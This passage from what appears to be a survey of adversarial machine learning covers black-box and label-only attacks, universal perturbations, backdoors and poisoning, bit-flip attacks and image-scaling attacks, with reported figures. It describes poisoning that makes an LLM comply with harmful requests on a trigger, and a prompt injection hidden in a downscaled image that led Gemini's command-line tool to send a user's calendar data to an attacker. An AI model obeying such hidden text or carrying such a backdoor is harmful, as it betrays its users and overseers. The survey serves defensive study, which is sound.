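where F is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the step size. These inputs explore the directions in which the substitute's answer changes fastest, so their labels help it to copy the target's boundaries. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful. After a few rounds, the attacker runs FGSM or another white-box attack on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

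The company MetaMind hosted one of the targets, a digit classifier whose design and weights it kept hidden. When the attack started from 150 MNIST digits, the altered digits fooled the classifier 84.24% of the time at an L∞ budget of 0.3. When it started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%. The substitute built from the drawn digits read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so a substitute evidently does not have to be accurate to be useful.

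Because the collection doubles every round, 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues let it double three times and then added only 400 inputs per round, for a total of

100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries

They also alternated the sign of λ from time to time. The table shows how often the resulting digits fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, linear substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, linear substitute |
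|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the savings | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were easy targets. Both models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, and Amazon's was a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier.

Substitutes also expose defenses that merely hide the gradient. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a network with FGSM at a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.4. FGSM succeeded 43.29% of the time when computed on the network itself and 71.25% when computed on a substitute. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the network's own gradient must have been misleading. After training at a budget of 0.3, the substitute no longer did better, and its attack at 0.4 succeeded only 10.30% of the time. However, these tests used only the one-step FGSM.

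Transfer now works against much larger models, and the attacker may not have to query them while building the attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% against ten commercial models that accept both text and images.

### Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did without a substitute. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient one value at a time:

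slope for value i ≈ [f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by h)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce. If h is 0.01 and the two values of f are 1.203 and 1.197, the slope is (1.203 − 1.197)/0.02 = 0.3.

Estimating the gradient takes many queries. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so a full gradient requires 536,406 queries, two for each value. Chen and colleagues instead updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time. They also searched for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern and enlarged it to fit the picture, which left far fewer values to adjust.

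With a limit of 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries, the attack produced a wrong label for 88.9% of 150 ImageNet pictures and took about 20 minutes per picture. The average L2 change was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which has full access to the network. Forcing the network to give a specific wrong label took much longer. In one deliberately difficult case, getting it to label a picture of a bagel as a "grand piano" took 20,000 steps and more than four hours.

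In the same study, substitute models produced the chosen label in at most 11.48% of attempts on the color pictures of CIFAR-10, compared with about 97% for the estimated gradients. Chen and colleagues considered substitutes impractical for ImageNet because the attacker would have to train a network nearly as capable as the target.

Later attacks that use the model's confidence scores often don't use the gradient at all. The Square Attack of 2020 makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), it often needs only a few dozen queries.

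### Searching with labels alone

Many services return a label and nothing else. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack for this case. Most attacks start from the original picture and move away until the label changes, but this one starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and moves toward the original:

1. Start from random noise that the model does not give the original's label. For a chosen label, start from a real picture with that label.
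2. Take a small random step sideways that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. Take a small step toward the original.
4. Keep the new picture if it still has the wrong label. Otherwise, discard it and try another direction.

The program adjusts the step sizes as it goes. Close to the boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, and if far fewer do, the steps are too long. The search ends when the steps toward the original shrink to almost zero.

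On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million predictions per picture. DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradients, and the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack's median squared change was only a third larger than DeepFool's, and less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest change can stop far sooner. In one run that started from a picture of a Dalmatian, after about 10,000 queries a person would clearly see a cat, but the network still labeled the picture a Dalmatian.

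Defensive distillation gave little protection because the attack uses no gradients. Two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognize brands and celebrities, were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the changes to the images had to be much larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

Label-only attacks have since become far cheaper. Several newer ones rely on the observation that effective L∞ changes often move every value up or down by the full budget, as FGSM does. The attacker therefore looks only for a list d of plus and minus signs:

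minimize g(d), the smallest r for which the model gives x + r·d a wrong label

The search flips the signs in a large block of values, keeps the flip if g(d) falls, then moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that this kind of search gradually approximates the signs of the true gradient. They cite earlier results in which having the right signs for only the largest 20% to 30% of the slopes was enough for success rates above 70%.

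When the attacker wants a particular label, most lists of signs never lead to an image that the network gives that label, however large the change. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) get their first list by comparing the original with a real picture that has the chosen label, then try many altered versions of that picture.

| Label-only attack | Wrong label wanted | L∞ budget | Queries | Success |
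|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet | Any | 0.05 | 50 | 55% |
| Same | Any | 0.05 | 500 | 92% |
| Same | Any | 0.05 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet | Any | 0.03 | 5,000 | 93.9% |
| Same | Chosen | 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |
| Same, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Chosen | 0.03 | 5,000 | 5.7% |

The number of queries fell from 1.2 million to a few dozen partly because the task changed. Brendel and colleagues looked for the smallest change they could find, while the newer attacks stop once the change is within a budget. Those budgets are also generous, since 0.05 is about 13 gray levels and 0.2 is 51. Even so, the usual rule that label-only attacks need thousands of queries no longer holds for an attacker who will accept any wrong label from an ordinary network. An attacker who wants a chosen label does much better with more reference pictures. Using 30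 instead of one raised the success rate of Yuan and colleagues on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%.

### One change for every picture

All of these attacks compute a new change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that would fool a network on most pictures. They built it up from a collection of training pictures:

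1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next picture. If the label changes, go on to another picture.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes this picture across a boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, move it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Go through the collection again until v fools the network on a large enough share of the pictures.

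Each addition could undo the effect on earlier pictures, but in practice the method worked well. With 10,000 training pictures and a budget of 10 gray levels per value, it gave these results on 50,000 new ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Labels changed by its own perturbation | Labels changed by the one made for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
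| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These "fooling rates" count every change of label, even for pictures the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite error rates. Even so, an attacker could add the VGG-19 perturbation to a picture they had never analyzed, send it to an unknown network, and have a better than even chance of changing the answer. Perturbations made for GoogLeNet transferred less well, at 39% to 46%.

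A universal perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet label, changed the network's answer on more than 30% of new pictures. The attacker does not choose the wrong label, but most pictures moved to one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy especially large regions of image space. After VGG-F was retrained on pictures with universal perturbations added, a newly computed perturbation still changed its answer on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%.

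### The smallest change and the most confident error

DeepFool and the Boundary Attack look for the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli, who expect a real attacker to use the whole budget to make the model as wrong as possible, have the attacker solve

maximize [highest score of any wrong label − score of the right label], subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where d_max is the budget. For a chosen wrong label, the attacker maximizes that label's lead over all the others.

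The smallest change that fools a model measures how sensitive the model is. A defender usually wants to know how often an attacker with a given budget would succeed, which an average distance doesn't show. Suppose the nearest error is at distance 4 for every picture given to network A, while for network B it is at distance 1 for half of the pictures and 7 for the rest. Both averages are 4. An attacker with a budget of 2 never fools A but fools B half the time. With a budget of 5, the attacker always fools A and still fools B half the time.

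Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the attacker's budget. In their example, from the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, a defense that rejected unusual inputs helped against small changes, but larger changes made an altered picture of laundry detergent look just like a genuine cup to the classifier. A test at a single small budget would have greatly overstated the defense's strength.

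*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) supplies the figures for a current curve. It reports a transfer attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that aims for a chosen wrong description of a picture:

| L∞ budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

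*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found that attacks almost never succeeded at 4 gray levels but succeeded much more often at 16. Testing only at 4, the usual ImageNet budget, would make these models look nearly safe from this kind of attack.

The case against smallest-change attacks is weaker if the tester records the distance for every picture, because those distances give the same curve. But an input that barely crosses the decision boundary may stop working after slight camera noise or on another model. Biggio and Roli note that high-confidence examples transfer better, which matters to an attacker who must use a substitute model.

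### Words with two meanings

In most work on images, an attack is "targeted" if it aims for a particular wrong label. In the older classification of Barreno and colleagues, it is targeted if it aims at particular inputs, so an attack can be targeted in one sense but not the other. The "toaster" patch is targeted in the image sense but indiscriminate in the older one, because it works on any scene. Eyeglass frames that only hide the wearer's identity are targeted only in the older sense, because they protect one person and any other name will do. Biggio and Roli keep "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of inputs, and call an attack "error-specific" if it needs one particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any will do. The image sense is still in use, including by Yuan and colleagues in 2026.

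Papers differ on whether a "black-box" attacker can query the model. Chen and colleagues use the term only for attackers who can, and call those who cannot "no-box". *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) follows current usage, which divides black-box attacks into transfer-based and query-based, and query-based attacks into score-based and decision-based. Other papers call score-based attacks "soft-label" and decision-based attacks "hard-label". The MetaMind attack does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it uses thousands of queries to train the substitute and then relies on transfer.

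Even a single paper can use "adversarial example" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Papernot and colleagues first define an "adversarial sample" as any input made to cause a misclassification, then describe such samples as benign inputs with distortions added. Brendel and colleagues call any input "adversarial" if it meets the attacker's criterion, whether or not the model is wrong. By that definition, the ordinary photograph of a Dalmatian at the start of their search was already "adversarial", although the network labeled it correctly.

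Stating each property separately avoids most of this confusion, as in this comparison of four attacks:

| Axis | Eyeglass frames that hide identity | "Toaster" patch | MetaMind digits | Focused attack on a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage attacked | Finished model | Finished model | Finished model | Training data |
| Harm | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| Inputs affected | One person's photographs | Any scene | Any digit | One expected email |
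| Error wanted | Any other name | "Toaster" | Any wrong digit | "Spam", the only wrong answer |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box, with some transfer | Black-box, labels only | Likely words in the email |
| Method | Gradients | Gradients | Substitute and transfer | Misleading training emails |
| Scope of the change | One pattern for all the photographs | One pattern for all scenes | A new change for each digit | No change to the email |
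| Limit on the change | Area of the frames | Area of the patch | L∞ budget of 0.3 | None |

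## 2017 to 2026: altered training data, weights and software

A perturbation attack changes only the input to a finished model. Other attacks target the training data, the memory that holds the weights, or the software that prepares the input. A developer's usual safeguard, testing accuracy on clean inputs, misses most of these attacks.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access needed | Would a clean test reveal it? |
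|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | After deployment | The input | No |
| Backdoor | During training | The training process or some of the data | Rarely |
| Poisoning with correct labels | Before training | A few training pictures | Only if the test includes the one picture the attacker cares about |
| Bit flips | While the model runs | A program on the same hardware | Yes, but only after the flips |
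| Image scaling | After deployment | The input | No |

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Gu and colleagues, who used a Post-it note as a trigger to make a network misread a stop sign, call a network with a backdoor a "BadNet". The customer usually specifies the network's design, which prevents a dishonest supplier from adding a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. The same layers then have to both read signs and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a network to do both by adding copies of some training pictures with the trigger pasted on and a false label attached.

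"BadNets" (2017) first tested MNIST's handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 possible pairs of a true digit and a false one, a network was trained to label the true digit as the false one when the pixel was bright. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time.

The road-sign network had the harder task of finding signs in a whole scene and sorting them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored versions, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note.

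| | Honest network | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Stop signs with the trigger, read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

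Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by as much as 12 points in the bomb version, but the overall accuracy does not show this. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, at least of that version.

A sticker also covers part of a sign, which could cause some errors even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this with another network, which they had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square was present. The square lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, and that of the backdoored network from 86.4% to 1.3%.

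The backdoor partly survived when a user retrained the last layers to read Swedish signs. The retrained network had 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% when the user started from a network without the backdoor. The supplier could lower accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1% by strengthening the units that responded to the trigger before releasing the original network, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

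Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are supposed to recognize particular features and respond to them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can give any model a backdoor that nobody can find by submitting inputs. The method uses digital signatures, a kind of cryptography that shows who wrote a message. For certain training methods that learn from randomly chosen features, the supplier can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but this stronger result does not cover every way of training a deep network.

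### Trigger, patch and universal perturbation

A backdoor trigger, an adversarial patch and a universal perturbation can be hard to tell apart when watching a system fail, because each is one fixed pattern that changes the model's output on many different inputs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes them much as Gu and colleagues did, by whether the attacker found the weakness in the model or put it there.

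| | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial patch | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | The attacker planted it | Honest training left it | Honest training left it |
| Appearance | Almost anything the attacker likes | Whatever the search finds, in a confined area | Whatever the search finds, faint and over the whole picture |
| Other models it fools | Any with the same backdoor | Some, by transfer | Some, by transfer |

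*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because nobody planted it, and says backdoor triggers usually succeed more often than the patch, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, triggers can also be much smaller than patches and can cause more complex behavior than a wrong label. The same paper nevertheless considers an ordinary pixel trigger worse for the attacker than a patch, because both require altering the input but the trigger also requires access to the model.

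Attack names can be misleading. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) points out that the "universal adversarial triggers" of Wallace and others, which fool language models, are universal perturbations and involve no backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that real backdoor triggers have a practical advantage, because one trigger works on any input and on every model poisoned with it.

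Finding a pattern that works like a trigger may not prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a patch that worked like a trigger in an ordinary ImageNet network, although nobody had planted one. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger in another network. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that such accidental triggers, called "natural backdoors", caused many false alarms in TrojAI, a contest to detect backdoored models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that contestants could hardly distinguish from planted ones.

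*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looks for natural backdoors in models that process computer code. It separates these from universal perturbations because the backdoors come from accidental correlations in the training data. This distinction seems hard to apply, since a search for an adversarial patch exploits whatever the model has learned, which may well include the same correlations. Asking whether someone tampered with the training is a clearer test, but an inspector who has only the finished model may be unable to tell.

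### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

A person who checks a BadNet's training data may notice the false labels, such as a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a "clean-label" attack, in which every training picture has the label that a careful person would give it.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of a fish, t, for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and looks for an altered version x that solves

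minimize ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

Here f is the output of the network's next-to-last layer, a list of features from which the last layer picks a label. The first term moves the altered dog's features close to those of the fish, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original dog. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

The person labeling the altered picture sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the developer retrains the last layer, its decision boundary has to turn so that this picture falls on the dog side. The photograph of the fish, which the attacker has not altered, has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

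The poison is a training picture with a small perturbation. Before retraining, the network would classify the altered dog as a fish, so the picture is an adversarial example even in the narrow sense. Shafahi and colleagues also ran the attack with a strict L∞ limit of 2 gray levels out of 255, and it worked just as well. But the attack as a whole is not a perturbation attack, because the picture that the final network gets wrong is unaltered. It suits an attacker who cannot change that picture, for example because a security guard would stop anyone wearing odd glasses in front of the camera.

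Retraining on the poison also resembles adversarial training, because the network learns the correct label for an altered picture. As Shafahi and colleagues note, the retraining makes the network better at recognizing dogs altered in this way, but as a side effect it misreads the fish.

The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, each with a different target picture. In each trial, only the network's last layer was retrained, on 1,800 clean pictures and one poisoned picture. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The conditions favored the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, and could therefore fit every picture, including the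 poisoned one.

A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers changed, and the poison's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. To prevent this, they used 50 poisons made from different pictures, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In another test, the success rate was 53% for random airplanes and 70% for airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. A 30% overlay is a much larger change than 2 gray levels, so these poisons do not count as small perturbations, although people often could not see the overlay.

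The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisons that work on networks the attacker has not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from scratch.

### How many documents poison a language model

Developers of large language models take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need an unrealistic amount of poisoned text to attack a large model.

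Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a backdoor took a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mostly gave each model text in proportion to its size. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

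The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing perplexity, a score of how unpredictable the model's writing is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 indicates visibly damaged text, and the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. One possible reason why size made no difference is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

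In fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

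The result is strong evidence against measuring the threat as a percentage of the training data, but it does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might require more poisoned documents.

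### Flipping bits in the weights

While a network runs, its weights are stored in memory as ones and zeros, and an attacker may be able to change some of them through a hardware fault called Rowhammer. When a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of memory cells, electric charge can leak from neighboring rows and flip bits there. The program can thus corrupt data it has no permission to write.

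In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) worked out which bits do the most damage when flipped. They attacked networks whose weights are stored as whole numbers, often of 8 bits. In this format the first bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns a weight of 5 into −123. Most flips have a much smaller effect, and flipping 100 random bits lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet network ResNet-18 by less than 1%.

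The search is modeled on the fast gradient sign method, but it uses the gradient with respect to the bits of the weights. With B for the original bits and B′ for the altered ones, the attacker solves

maximize loss(B′) − loss(B), subject to B′ and B differing in at most N bits

N limits the number of flipped bits, much as the L0 norm limits the number of changed pixels, but this attack changes the network instead of the picture. In each round, the search finds the bit with the steepest slope in each layer, calculates the effect of flipping each one, and keeps the most harmful flip.

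Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 labels. In five trials on CIFAR-10, a smaller network with 8-bit weights needed 7 to 17 flips to fall to about chance accuracy. Rakin and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that Rowhammer can flip a chosen bit. In real memory chips, only some bits can flip, and only in a certain direction, so *DeepHammer* (2020) limits its search to those flips.

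Most networks now run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. It flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. One flip can be enough to damage a network if its weights are floating-point numbers, which store a size (the exponent) separately from the digits. In the 16-bit version, changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

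One flip of this kind took the ImageNet network ResNet50 from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08%, and four other networks also fell to 0.1% or less. These figures are the worst result in 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to eliminate over 99% of the networks' accuracy on average. Two other flips changed the digits instead of the exponent and did almost no harm.

The attack required unusual access. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed over a vulnerable bit. Error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, also had to be switched off. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

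Error correction has since become a weaker defense. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the 2025 attack. Some of these flips were too close together for error correction to repair. With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 GPU about once an hour on average, and it could also give an ordinary user full control of the system. The tests did not measure the accuracy of any network.

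Testing a network before deployment would not reveal the attack, because the bits flip later. If the flips make the network get nearly every input wrong, the problem is easy to notice. Flips that plant a backdoor, which Lin and colleagues mention from earlier research, would presumably be much harder to detect.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many image networks accept only one size of picture, often 224 pixels square, so a program has to shrink larger ones first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture that looked like a sheep to people but became a picture of a wolf when a standard program shrank it.

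Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to the small number of pixels that many shrinking methods use. The simplest method copies the nearest pixel, so shrinking a picture from 2,240 pixels square to 224 keeps one pixel in every block of 100. An attacker who changes only those pixels can decide what the network receives, while a person looking at the full-size picture still sees the original scene. Other common methods average a few neighboring pixels, but at this ratio they too ignore most of the picture.

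For a source picture S and a hidden picture T, the attacker solves

minimize ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

where scale is the shrinking program and ε is how far its output may differ from T. This is close to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, with the shrinking program in place of the network. The attack starts from an ordinary picture, keeps the change small and alters neither the model nor the software, so on paper it looks like a perturbation attack. But the network makes no mistake, because the picture it receives really does show a wolf. As Quiring and colleagues point out, the attack would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example.

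The attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the final size, but nothing about the network. Xiao and colleagues found that the default methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were all vulnerable. They also attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose settings they inferred with at most 150 test pictures. They hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services labeled every one "sheep" or "goat". Microsoft's service, which returns several tags per picture, tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

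The attack fails if the original picture is not much larger than the final one, and cropping or blurring the picture beforehand usually spoils it. A dark picture is also hard to hide in a white one without leaving visible dots. Quiring and colleagues developed a defense that cleans exactly the pixels the shrinking program will use, and they report that it stops every variant of the attack. They could analyze the problem completely because a shrinking program, unlike a neural network, has a simple, well-defined structure. They also warn that the same trick could hide a backdoor trigger in training pictures, where it would appear only after shrinking.

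By 2025 many models accepted pictures of various sizes, but the products built around them often still shrank large ones. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used this to hide written instructions in large pictures. The text became legible only in the shrunken picture, and the model then followed it, which makes the attack a form of prompt injection. It worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark.

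In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini's command-line tool a harmless-looking picture containing hidden text, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default settings for that connection let the model act without asking the user. The leak therefore depended on those permissions as well as on the hidden text.

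Later work made the attack more reliable. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts the picture in response to the model's answers and reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for pictures prepared without this feedback. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test than most studies of instructions in pictures. An attack succeeds only if the model misses the instruction at the picture's original size but reads it in the resized version.

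Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them, and to show users the exact picture the model receives. More importantly, it says, text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

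## 2018 to 2023: the dispute over what counts as an adversarial example

A picture of a sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when it is scaled down fits the usual definition of a perturbation attack, although the network correctly classifies the wolf it receives. The definition also excludes many patches and generated images that do cause mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that research on defenses was using the wrong definition, because no real attacker was known to work within the limits it set.

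Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used the same "standard rules," often without stating them. Under these rules, the attacker is given a randomly drawn starting point and may perturb it up to a limit measured in some norm. Many of these papers promised better security, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real systems face an attacker who follows such rules.

### Five sets of rules

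They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve.

| Rule set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
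| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain content or payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate in the second row has to get past software that recognizes the copyrighted match. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a thick border or a camera pointed at a television screen. The voice assistant example is weaker, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. It works only if somebody is in the room to become suspicious and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

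They looked for a real product or service where the attacker needs an indistinguishable change, and found none. A subtle change often helps, since it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works will use a visible one, or start from a different input.

Even if such a case turned up, a small norm would be a poor measure of whether people can see a change. Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

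The usual motivating examples were no more convincing. Some papers described a driver who slightly alters a license plate to avoid traffic tickets. A reading error would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better to use a clear spray that makes the plate overexposed in photographs. Someone who has to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would want a good prosthetic disguise, because printed eyeglass frames fool only the system.

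### Attacks that change nothing

The best-known example was the stop sign, which an attacker can simply knock over. Gilmer and colleagues add that wind also knocks signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts printed with road signs. A self-driving car must handle all these situations anyway. In their view, a sign reader that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

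They turned this point into a check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and waits for a mistake. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable, because each made some errors on ordinary test data, and many made more errors than the undefended model.

Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network design on unaltered pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker who submits random unaltered test pictures would need about 8 attempts on average to fool the adversarially trained network and about 21 to fool the ordinary one. Researchers can exclude pictures that the network misclassifies without any alteration from their success rates, as Eykholt and colleagues did with road signs, but an attacker can still use them.

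Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that checks whether a picture contains a hot dog, did something close to this attack for fun. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. They posted pictures that the app got wrong on Twitter, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest defense of the time, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attacks only had to keep the digit recognizable. One changed the background freely, except for pixels within two steps of a bright one, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle, trying new lines until the network got the digit wrong. Half of the time this took six tries or fewer, and the attack required no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training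 data.

The background changes were so large in every norm that a budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A better defense of the same kind would therefore not have stopped them. The test is not evidence against the network's performance within its own budget, where nobody had broken it despite many attempts.

### The case for small norms

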